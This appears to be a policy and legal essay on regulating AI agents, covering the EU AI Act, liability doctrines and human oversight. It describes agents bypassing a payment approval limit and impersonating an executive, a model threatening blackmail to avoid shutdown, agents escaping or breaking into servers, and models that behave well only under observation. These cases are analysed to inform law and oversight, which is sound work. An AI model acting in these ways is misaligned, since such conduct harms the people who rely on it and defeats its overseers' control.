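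Average adoption also matters less for loss of control than for employment. Even if three-quarters of businesses avoided AI, one agent with access to the wrong servers could do enormous damage. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility that an agent at some inconspicuous company "escapes" and copies itself, but they treat it as a misalignment problem, so they have to rely on their other premises to address it.

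"AI as Normal Technology" argues that dangerous behaviour shows up early because of how organisations adopt new technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone gave it more responsibility. A system that behaves well only while people are testing it is harder to catch this way. The paper treats such deception as an engineering problem and says developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote the paper, think the 2026 incidents support them, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. The incidents are some evidence for this view, but the behaviour of agents that hid their traces well would not have become public.

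Kapoor and Narayanan also say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI had not used them adequately. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Their premise about control outside the model therefore holds only as a claim about what companies can do, not what they will do. Even that claim may not hold for more capable agents, whose control they describe as unsolved, though they are "cautiously optimistic" that it can keep pace. Sabin (2026), in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem*, reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

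"AI as Normal Technology" argued in 2025 against restricting access to models' cyber capabilities, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their own weaknesses first. It said restrictions would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. By September 2026 its authors thought it plausible that agents would upset this balance and called for urgent action, though they still want to strengthen defenders.

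Even if the objections to restricting access are entirely right, it doesn't follow that governments should leave development alone. That inference seems to be the weakest step in the argument. A rule that a company must keep its test agents off the internet limits how the company works without restricting who may have the model, so most of the objections to nonproliferation don't apply to it.

### The critics and the replies

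Some critics expect AI to become much more capable soon. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will cover the full range of human ability. If it will, theahura considers it almost a tautology that no jobs remain, and has yet to hear why any given task should stay out of AI's reach. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thinks superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if trends continue.

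Narayanan replies that a lot of work has no precise specification, because part of the job is figuring out what to do next. He thinks people are very unlikely to leave such work to AI, because of "unknown unknowns". He also says the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take that prospect seriously, but report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced for them.

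That test predates the models of November 2026. In the same month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, most likely because AI was helping with the research. Both findings can be true, since Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks that are easy to check and open-ended ones. But if AI can speed up research without being able to write a good paper on its own, testing whether its papers are rejected gives little early warning.

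Another critic, oliviahelens, objects to the logic of the argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology* agrees that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035. But the version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, argues that it does not follow from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they start by assuming this continuity, and expect familiar patterns to apply to AI unless specific evidence shows otherwise. The disagreement is also partly about the word "normal", which they use for anything up to and including electricity.

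The critics who matter most for regulation accept the normal-technology view of AI's economic effects but reject its account of risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) answers one of them. He agrees that the macroeconomic picture so far fits a normal technology, but he points to cyberattacks and biological weapons, expects AI to become dangerous quickly in many new fields, and would let governments restrict what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extraordinary intervention has serious downsides and that governments can build resilience without it. They acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience, which is a problem for their argument because it relies on downstream defences that still have to be built.

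Many AI safety researchers saw the summer's incidents as an alignment crisis that will get worse as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan think further investment in control is likely to achieve more than further investment in alignment. They also deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and propose identifying specific risks, starting with cyberattacks, and defending against each. This approach only covers dangers that someone has thought of, which makes it a slightly odd position for Narayanan, who argues that people will keep open-ended work for themselves because of unknown unknowns.

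### How far the authors have moved

Kapoor and Narayanan fairly say that many of their framework's distinctive claims have held up, but their policy positions have changed more than this suggests. In 2025 they approved of regulators who concentrated on use rather than development. By September 2026 they wanted the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they called standards for organisational governance a key way to "pace the frontier". Neither measure depends on the model behaving well, so they have not adopted alignment as their approach. But both measures apply to the developer, and could apply before it releases anything. This makes them closer to the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models than to its list of high-risk uses.

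The essay offers only qualified support for product-safety law. It argues that assessing risk before deployment suits AI poorly, and a conformity assessment does just that. It also doubts the value of labelling a whole field such as hiring "high-risk", because the tasks in it range from deciding about people to reading scanned documents. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who treat existing governance as fixed and insist that technology fit around it. That criticism presumably applies to the Commission spokesperson who said that the EU already has everything in place.

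## The case that product-safety rules miss loss of control

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt also doubt that the EU has everything in place, after examining the AI Act's duties one at a time. They accept that the Act applies to most agents, but argue that it has a problem of "regulatory fit" because lawmakers wrote the duties for systems that, unlike agents, change little after they are sold.

### A law about objects

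On their account, the Act tacitly rests on three assumptions: that an AI system's boundaries can be identified when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among people and companies with distinct roles. These assumptions hold well enough for a program that scores exam papers, but all three may fail for an agent once its users connect it to new tools and it starts interacting with other companies' software.

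Gardhouse and colleagues call this approach artifact-centric governance. It attaches duties to a technical object, such as a model or a system, and looks for the danger inside it. They mention pricing software at German petrol stations, which researchers found had colluded to raise margins at drivers' expense. An inspector who examined one station's program might have found nothing wrong, because the harm came from how the programs responded to each other.

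The Act's heavier duties depend on a system's intended use or, for a model, on its capabilities, estimated mainly from the computing power used in training. Neither changes when an office manager gives an existing agent a company credit card, although the agent can now do much more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that safety is not a property of a model. Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to look at the tools and permissions around an agent and to make more use of contract, tort and financial law.

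The criticism is a little unfair on stability, because Article 9 imposes a continuing duty to manage risks, which Gardhouse and colleagues themselves call "a partial corrective". But that duty only helps if the agent is classified as high-risk.

### An office agent and a late book

Suppose a software firm sells an office agent that can send email, spend money and write code. The agent runs on another company's general-purpose model, which is capable enough to be classed as having systemic risk. A small publisher subscribes, and an editor tells the agent to get a late book printed in time for a trade fair. The printer is fully booked but will postpone another job if it gets a €30,000 deposit that day. Payments above €5,000 need approval from the finance manager, who is on a flight. The agent writes a script that splits the deposit into seven payments below the limit, then emails the printer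 in the managing director's name to confirm, and the book arrives on time.

Nobody asked the agent to get round the approval limit, and no part of it malfunctioned. The publisher can still switch the agent off, so it hasn't fully lost control. But its staff relied on the limit to control the agent's spending, and the limit failed. An agent that gets round a spending limit might also try to get round a shutdown command.

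*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes a real incident from February 2026 in which a volunteer rejected an AI agent's software contribution. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer, without being told to.

### Whether the agent is high-risk

Annex III's list of high-risk uses does not include paying printers. If the office agent is outside the high-risk class, the Act "merely encourages" its provider to follow the high-risk requirements, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026).

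A defender of the Act can reply that authorities may read "intended purpose" broadly, and the European Commission plans to do so. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this classification if the firm's advertisements show the agent shortlisting job applicants. This is a serious answer to the claim that providers can choose their own risk class, and Gardhouse and colleagues welcome it. But the guidelines are a non-binding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

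The broad reading also covers the agent for a reason unrelated to control. If the software firm forgets to exclude hiring, its agent becomes high-risk because someone might use it to rank applicants. If the firm excludes hiring and every other listed use in all its documents, the same agent with the same access to a bank account is not high-risk. The agent's tendency to get round spending limits doesn't affect its classification in either case.

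The exclusion also affects who is responsible if the publisher does use the agent to rank applicants. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test for agents, argues that the software firm that provides the agent then has the high-risk duties, because a user's request cannot change what a system is intended for. That seems right if the firm never ruled out hiring. If the firm did rule it out, the publisher has changed the agent's purpose and becomes the provider under Article 25. The firm would normally have to give the publisher technical documentation, explain known failures and allow access for testing. Under the Omnibus, it owes none of this help if it "clearly specified" that customers should not turn the agent into a high-risk system, so the publisher has a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

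The Commission can add uses to Annex III without new legislation, and it reviews the list every year. But it can only add uses within the eight existing areas, which don't include general office work.

### What the duties would do about the payment

The table shows who would owe what, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

| Party | Duties in any case | Further duties if the agent is high-risk |
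| --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build on it | Agree by contract what information and technical help to give the system provider |
| System provider (the software firm) | Mainly transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with an AI | Manage risks; achieve suitable accuracy and robustness; design for human oversight; monitor the agent after sale; report serious incidents |
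| Deployer (the publisher) | Very few | Follow the instructions; put competent people in charge of oversight; monitor the agent and keep its logs; suspend it if certain risks appear |

Even if the office agent were high-risk, the duties in the last column would not fit the split payment well. Article 15 requires accuracy, which assumes there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is plainly correct. The publisher's agent has a different problem, because the late book counts as a success if the software firm measures accuracy by completed tasks.

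Article 15 also requires robustness, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider more promising. But the Act describes robustness mostly as resistance to faults, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. The agent had no fault for a backup to correct. Gardhouse and colleagues find that Article 15 largely doesn't cover agents pursuing goals in unintended ways. They see a related weakness in Article 14, on human oversight, which assumes that people can follow what an agent is doing and stop it in time.

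Article 9 is broader, but it deals with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The split payment injured nobody and probably violated nobody's rights. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit attribute the strain between product safety and fundamental rights partly to the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than law, and partly to path dependence, the tendency of institutions to keep working as they were first set up. Product inspectors are used to testing against technical standards, while courts in rights cases weigh one person's interests against others. Their argument concerns the Act's design in general, but the office agent example suggests a further difficulty. People can lose control of an agent well before it injures anyone or infringes a right, so inspectors and courts may both notice the problem late.

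Much of this could change without amending the Act. "Robustness" is vague, and the committee writing the standards could decide that a robust agent is one that stays within its permissions even when breaking them would let it finish the job. A provider would then have to test its agent on cases like the late book. EU machinery law already has a similar rule, which requires a learning machine to stay within its defined task. Gardhouse and Oueslati themselves want the standards to spell out how accuracy, robustness and human oversight apply to agents.

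Progress has been slow. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026. The others were still in development then. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, was still discussing in November whether to make agents one of its work streams.

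Most members of the standards committee come from industry, and the European Ombudswoman has pressed the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). A standard also can't widen the high-risk class. A software firm that has excluded every listed high-risk use doesn't have to run the committee's test for staying within permissions, however well the test is written.

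### Too many hands

Suppose the publisher complains. The software firm says its manual recommended a daily spending cap, which the publisher never switched on. The publisher says its own approval limit should have been enough. The payment tool's maker says the tool correctly processed seven valid payments. The model provider says it warned customers that the model "may take unexpected actions", and that it did not know anyone would connect the model to a bank account with a limit on single payments.

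Gardhouse and colleagues call this the many-hands problem, in which several parties influence what an agent does but none has a complete view of the risk or full responsibility for it. The Act recognises that AI has a supply chain and gives each party its own duties. But parties further down the chain need information from those further up to meet their duties, and the model provider's duty to give customers a "good understanding" of the model is so vague that a general warning could satisfy it. The publisher arguably had the most control over what happened, because it decided which accounts the agent could reach, yet it has the lightest duties. Gardhouse and colleagues find that, even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to put into practice the oversight measures that the provider must design and explain.

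The maker of the payment tool has no defined role as a provider or deployer, though it may have been able to prevent the problem most easily, by applying approval limits to the total sent to one recipient. The Act mostly relies on contracts with the providers of high-risk systems to govern such companies. Gardhouse and colleagues consider tool makers perhaps the hardest part of the many-hands problem.

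Incident reporting is also harder in this case because the evidence is scattered across four companies. A provider has to report a serious incident once someone can establish a causal link to its system or model. The publisher has the emails, the software firm has the agent's logs, and the payment company has the transactions. The model provider may have test results showing that the model often bypasses approval steps. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body should pool the information that companies already have to collect under the Act.

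The many-hands problem is old, and product law has ways of dealing with it. A car contains parts from hundreds of suppliers, but its manufacturer is responsible for the whole car. The same approach could work for agents when one company trains the model and sells the finished agent. The AI Office then supervises both, and the company can't blame a supplier for the model's behaviour. This wouldn't resolve the dispute over the late book. The software firm in that case is the closest equivalent to a carmaker, but it doesn't choose all the parts because its customers keep adding new ones.

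### The duties on the model provider

The Act's defenders have a better answer in the chapter on general-purpose models, because the software firm can't avoid that chapter's duties by excluding high-risk uses. Providers that follow the Code of Practice must test a model as part of an agent with tools, and must treat an ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can decide whether it is classified as having systemic risk, but calls its views on agents "only preliminary at this stage".

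It also makes sense to look in the model for the behaviour behind the split payment. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a general business goal and access to a simulated company's emails. When Claude read that executives planned to shut it down, it threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A developer that finds such a tendency before release can try to train it out, which benefits every company that later builds on the model. Gardhouse and colleagues call this chapter the Act's most significant response to agents that perform their tasks in harmful ways.

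The model provider's duties fill only part of the gap. One misdirected deposit is far too small to be a systemic risk, so the provider has to look for the general tendency but doesn't have to prevent that deposit. If the software firm had used a less capable model, below the systemic-risk class, nobody would have had to look for the tendency either. A model provider also can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions that its customers will choose.

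The Code also explains how to find a problem much more clearly than how to fix it. Gardhouse and colleagues think its safeguards suit a model that does one harmful thing on request but help far less with an agent that gradually adopts bad strategies during a long task. Gardhouse and Oueslati ask the AI Office to explain what would count as adequate mitigation of loss of control for agents.

Enforcement has started modestly. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies changed afterwards. An open letter to EU leaders, also described by Uuk, argues that officials need the capacity to check such answers because the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. That capacity is still limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement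 starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Agents that nobody can safely test

Gardhouse and colleagues mostly discuss agents that companies can buy today. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a 2024 article in *Science* by Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, is about future agents that plan over long periods far better than people do. It argues that if such an agent pursues a reward that people can withhold, it has an incentive to deceive them or take away their control over the reward.

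Testing may not reveal this. If the agent can tell that it is being tested and cannot escape, its best strategy is to behave well, so passing the test proves little. Testing it where it could escape is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this type, and control the resources needed to make them. The difficulty of testing is a deeper objection to product-safety law than the problem of many hands, because conformity assessments depend on reliable tests.

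The incidents of 2026 partly support the argument. The Gemini break-ins show that testing can harm outsiders, but Soares reports that the model had guessed credentials it believed were within the scope of the exercise. That looks more like a misunderstanding than a plan to escape, and the test did reveal it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research showing that models can often distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, which is one of the conditions for the deception that worries Cohen. None of this shows that today's agents plan well enough to exploit that difference over long periods.

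The usual ban on selling unproven products could keep an untestable agent off the market, but it would be more likely to do so if an outside body had to approve the most capable models before release. Under the Act, the provider chooses most of the tests and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A ban on sale also comes too late if the agent escapes while its developer is still testing it.

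## The case for regulating AI behaviour without deciding whether AI has goals

Cohen and colleagues describe future agents in terms of the rewards they pursue. Some people think such language is misleading for software, while others see no other way to describe a program that splits a payment to get under a limit. Several legal scholars think courts and regulators can treat an AI system as something that acts, and hold people responsible for what it does, without deciding whether it intends anything.

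In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) defines an AI agent by its technical abilities and expressly sets aside moral agency and legal personhood, so his description of AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors" need not be read as a claim about minds.

### When liability depends on intent

Two Yale law professors, Ayres and Balkin (2024), give the clearest statement of this position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They start by noting that many legal rules depend on a person's state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a list of a politician's crimes, and it produces dates and charges for crimes that never happened. Nobody at the company saw the list, so nobody there knew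 it was false. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. If courts still require proof of malice, the company may escape liability simply because it used software.

Courts already judge people whose minds they can't inspect. They sometimes presume that a person intended an injury if he knew his act was practically certain to cause it. In negligence cases, they ignore intention and apply an objective standard, so a driver who honestly thought he was being careful is still liable if a reasonable person would have slowed down.

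Ayres and Balkin want courts to use two methods for AI. Courts would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule for humans requires knowledge, recklessness or purpose, courts would instead require the people who design, maintain and use the program to act reasonably. A stricter standard would still apply where the law demands more than reasonable conduct, as it does of fiduciaries who manage others' money.

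Ayres and Balkin's approach might apply to the office agent that emailed a printer in the managing director's name. Suppose the publisher refuses to pay the rest of the bill, and the printer, which has already postponed another customer's job, sues for deceit. Deceit normally requires that someone knew a statement was false. No one at the publisher knew about the email, and the agent isn't a person whose knowledge counts. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the court would presume that the agent intended the foreseeable result of its email, which was that the printer believed the director had approved the order. The publisher would then be responsible for the email much as if an employee had written it, and neither side would need an expert to testify about whether the agent really meant to deceive.

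Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law considers people's intentions. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the defendant had some understanding that the messages were frightening, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of a wrong verdict. Today's AI programs have no political liberty and don't censor themselves out of fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give them, or the companies behind them, the same protection.

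Ayres and Balkin think current AI does not have intentions as humans do. But most of their proposal would still work if they were wrong, because it relies on presumed intentions and objective standards, which courts also apply to people. Only their argument about liberty would need another look if a court decided that an AI system had freedoms of its own.

### Who is responsible

Ayres and Balkin call human beings "the real parties in interest" in disputes about AI. A company that uses an AI program is responsible for what the program does on its behalf, and can't get out of a contract by pleading that it didn't know what the program was doing. A company that designs, trains or supervises a program carelessly is liable for the resulting harm. Anyone who hosts a program for others also has a duty to make it reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm.

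In the politician's case, Ayres and Balkin compare the chatbot to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, because a language model doesn't research a story before publishing it. Its designers would have to choose training material carefully, filter and test what it produces, and update their safeguards. A supporter of the tool framing could accept nearly all of this. Unlike the tool framing, though, Ayres and Balkin's approach doesn't require tracing each thing an AI program does back to a human decision, only finding the people who created the risk.

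Their approach depends heavily on the word "reasonable". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that negligence law uses the standard of a reasonable person, which isn't straightforward to adapt to a "reasonable robot". *Acting with AI* (2026) adds that most judges and juries lack the expertise to decide whether an AI system's outputs were reasonable. It proposes that they instead examine how the developer built the system, including whether the agent must check its constraints before acting and whether its logs show where it departed from its instructions. A court could then ask whether the office agent had to confirm a €30,000 commitment with a person, which is much easier to answer than whether seven smaller payments were a reasonable way to get a book printed.

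### Agents, employees and animals

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A computer program can't agree to anything in this sense, and the *Restatement* classes programs, "at present", as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems rather than applying it directly, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly treats it as a list of harms to avoid.

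The comparison fails mainly because the usual ways of controlling human agents may not work on AI agents. A company can give a sales manager a share of the profits, review her work and sue her if she cheats. Kolt notes that an AI agent doesn't necessarily care about money or reputation, and may work too fast for anyone to review. Developers could try to make agents value money or freedom so that penalties would deter them, but an agent with its own financial interests might put them ahead of its user's, and one that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Kolt also thinks the trouble with AI agents is often incompetence rather than disloyalty. Many failures do come from incompetence, but the office agent's did not, since it was quite competent.

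An employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues for treating AI in the same way. The victim then doesn't have to find a defect in an opaque system, which Lior thinks is very difficult under American product liability law. But *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that this kind of liability applies only if the principal had enough control and the agent acted within the boundaries of employment. An employer will usually have to pay if a delivery driver crashes while hurrying to finish his round, but usually not if he takes the van to rob a bank. An AI agent that has escaped its operator's control and is doing something nobody asked for looks more like the bank robber, so the employment comparison protects the operator in the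 cases where the loss of control is worst. The *Restatement* reduces this gap by also making principals liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising an agent, but only where harm was foreseeable.

The law on animals deals with escape much better, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether the animal meant to cause harm. In England and Wales, statute generally makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species strictly liable for any damage it does. For other animals, the keeper is liable only under further conditions, such as that the animal had characteristics unusual for its species. An article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gives an example of a similar rule in traditional common law. If a farmer's pet wolf escapes and kills two of a neighbour's chickens, the farmer must pay even if the wolf had always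 been tame. If the pet were a chihuahua, the neighbour might have to show that it had been violent before. The article suggests applying the rule for the wolf to particularly risky AI, such as autonomous weapons.

Lior objects to this comparison because animals have needs of their own, whereas people create AI for human purposes, and because it would be arbitrary to class AI systems as wild or tame when nobody can see how they reach decisions. The first objection has lost some force since 2020, because agents now sometimes do things that neither their makers nor their users wanted. Classification is still difficult, because AI companies release new models every few months and can change a model's behaviour with an update, whereas people have known for thousands of years what wolves are like. The comparison also puts the burden on the keeper, and the business using an AI agent may know far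 less about its dangers than the company that trained the model.

### The intentional stance

The usual philosophical justification for talking about a machine's goals comes from Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Predicting a chess computer's next move from its circuits or code would take far too long. It is easier for an opponent to assume that the computer wants to win, knows where the pieces are and will choose a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and the reason to use it is that its predictions tend to be right.

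Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think courts have long done something similar. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although a company has no mind. Gervais and Nay conclude that legal intent is a tool for allocating responsibility rather than a description of anyone's mental state.

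In one of their experiments, they asked an AI agent to build a working server program, then sabotaged the job with missing software, denied permissions and corrupted settings, varying the order and severity over fifty trials. They report evidence that agents persist with a goal under such conditions, and note that courts treat this sort of persistence as a sign of purpose in people.

One objection is that a useful description may still be false. Assuming that a chess computer wants to win makes it easier to beat, but doesn't prove that it wants anything. The philosopher John Searle argued that whatever meaning a computer's states seem to have comes from the people who designed it. Dennett thought that having beliefs and desires was little more than being reliably predictable to someone who assumes you have them, though many philosophers disagree with him. Gervais and Nay reply that the law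 has never required intent to originate in the entity that has it, since companies and automated contracting systems also get theirs from people.

Their reply works for assigning blame afterwards, but a regulator also wants to know what an agent will do next, and more than one goal can fit the same behaviour. Suppose the office agent respects its spending limit in a hundred tests. It may be following the publisher's wishes or avoiding transactions that someone is likely to check. Both descriptions predict the hundred results, and they predict different behaviour only once the checks stop. A regulator needs to know which description will still be accurate then, without having to decide whether the agent's goals are real in Searle's sense.

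### Models as insiders

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026) that companies should treat advanced AI models as they treat senior staff. Companies can't read the minds of either, but they still let senior staff handle money and secrets. Nadella thinks of models as insider risks "not because they are necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment.

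Nadella's remedies come from ordinary corporate security. A company should establish who is acting, limit their privileges, log what they do and contain the damage they could cause. For an AI model, these controls have to be outside the model, where it can't tamper with them, and the model shouldn't control the evidence about its own conduct. An authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. Nadella would also have models test one another, but he warns that relying on this alone could leave a company with one opaque model watching another. If the publisher followed this advice, its bank would apply the €5,000 limit to the total paid to each recipient, and the finance manager would check the bank's records rather than the agent's summary.

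Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same controls. But human insiders are also restrained by fear of dismissal or prison, and by how little one person can do in a short time. Neither restraint applies to a fleet of AI agents, so the technical controls matter more. In his essay, Nadella advises companies rather than proposing legislation, and he tells them that a model provider's assurances don't relieve them of responsibility. This advice is sensible for a bank, but a small publisher can't build its own containment system, and the argument also suits a company that sells AI.

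### Blaming the machine

Some critics worry that if courts and companies describe AI systems as agents, the firms behind them will blame the systems for what they do. Kolt discusses this as the "computer as scapegoat" problem. Agency law could make it worse, because a principal's liability often depends on how much control the principal had. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their AI programs.

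Ayres and Balkin designed their proposal to prevent this. A court would ascribe intention to a program only as a step towards holding a person or company liable, and replacing an employee with an agent doesn't lower anyone's duty of care. But their presumption covers only foreseeable consequences, which leaves firms another excuse. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that developers will claim they couldn't have foreseen the exact chain of events, and argues that accepting this excuse would misplace responsibility. That seems right. A developer that knows its agents tend to get round limits can foresee that one will overspend, even if it didn't predict seven payments to a printer. Kolt would avoid some of these disputes by assigning liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

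It is harder to know what to do when no responsible person can be found. The scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), notes that non-human legal persons have existed for two thousand years, from Roman associations to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. Each had human officeholders a court could question or replace, but an AI agent sometimes has nobody in that role. She doesn't think legal personhood would solve the problem.

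*How to Count AIs* (2026) goes further, arguing that holding humans liable will often be insufficient, so the law must punish and reward AI agents directly, "regardless of their metaphysical properties", with sanctions that impede their goals. A court could do this without deciding whether an AI is conscious, but it would have to identify the AI's goals in order to impede them. It would also have to work out which of many AIs to punish, a problem the paper emphasises. And until such sanctions are shown to work, a firm could cite its agent's punishment as a reason not to be punished itself.

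### Good behaviour under observation

Rules about behaviour share the weakness that Cohen and colleagues see in testing, since a system may behave well only when someone is watching. Kolt notes that a system's written reasoning might not reflect how it actually operates, so reading it may not help. He also cites research in which developers trained language models to be deceptive, and the deception survived safety training. The experiment shows that a developer could miss such behaviour if it arose by itself, though it doesn't show that it does.

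Liability rules don't depend on catching the problem in advance, since a court can examine what the agent did after it stopped behaving well. But liability helps little if the damage exceeds what any company could pay, or if the agent concealed it. Nadella's approach suits hidden misbehaviour better because he tells companies to assume from the start that a model is compromised, however well it has performed. The containment still has to hold against a model that may be trying to escape, and he accepts that more advanced models will need more advanced containment.

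Regulators can also ask about a model's propensities, which are its tendencies to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its abilities. The EU's Code of Practice already tells developers to consider propensities. Researchers can test whether a model acts differently when its input suggests nobody is watching, and they don't have to decide whether the model has a mind to do so. They can vary the signs of a test, compare the results with records of ordinary use and look for differences inside the model. A regulator that accepted only the results of announced tests would miss much of this evidence.

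## Does the EU's human oversight duty assume a passive system?

If a model behaves well only while someone is watching, safety depends heavily on the person who oversees it in everyday use. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and Article 26 requires deployers to appoint those people. Critics say lawmakers wrote both articles for software that only produces an answer for someone to use.

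Suppose a bank has a tool that scores loan applicants, and a loan officer considers each score before she decides. The bank then buys a lending agent that does the whole job. The agent reads applicants' bank statements, emails them for missing documents, sets credit limits and pays out small loans, taking 600 actions an hour. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use, so the same oversight duties will apply to both systems from December 2027.

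### The five abilities in Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the text as amended in July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do. These include understanding what the system can and can't do, and monitoring it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". This works if the provider can describe the system's limits in advance and if a problem looks unusual when it happens. The scoring tool's provider can measure how often the tool is wrong about, say, self-employed applicants, and tell the bank. The lending agent is much harder to describe because it may take different steps each time it does the same job. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, also point out that many violations lie in a sequence of actions rather than in any one of them. An agent that reads a customer's file and then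 sends an email may have leaked the file, but an officer who checked each action separately would see nothing unusual.

Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 mentions this "in particular" for systems that give people information or recommendations for their own decisions, which is the best evidence in the text that lawmakers had advisory systems in mind. The loan officer has to act on each score, which gives her a chance to disagree, but a supervisor who trusts the lending agent too much doesn't have to do anything, because the agent pays out unless someone steps in.

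Article 14 requires only awareness, and a warning in the manual might be enough to provide it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) casts doubt on whether this helps. Green surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and compared their assumptions with existing research on how people use such algorithms. He concluded that people seem unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed algorithms and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green did not test any overseers himself. Much of his evidence comes from tools that give advice, which makes his conclusion more worrying for Article 14, since the duty may fail even for the scoring tool.

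The list also includes interpreting the output correctly. For the scoring tool, this mostly requires explaining the score. The officer sees a score of 540 and, with the right software, the factors that lowered it. The lending agent's output is everything it does, including hundreds of database queries and emails that nobody reads. Its log may contain a reason for each step, but that may not be why the agent took it.

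Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An officer can simply ignore a score, but once the agent has paid out a loan, the bank has to ask for the money back. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, stress that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approved it. They suggest having agents write drafts or pending entries where possible. For example, the lending agent could schedule each payment for the next morning, giving an officer the afternoon to cancel it.

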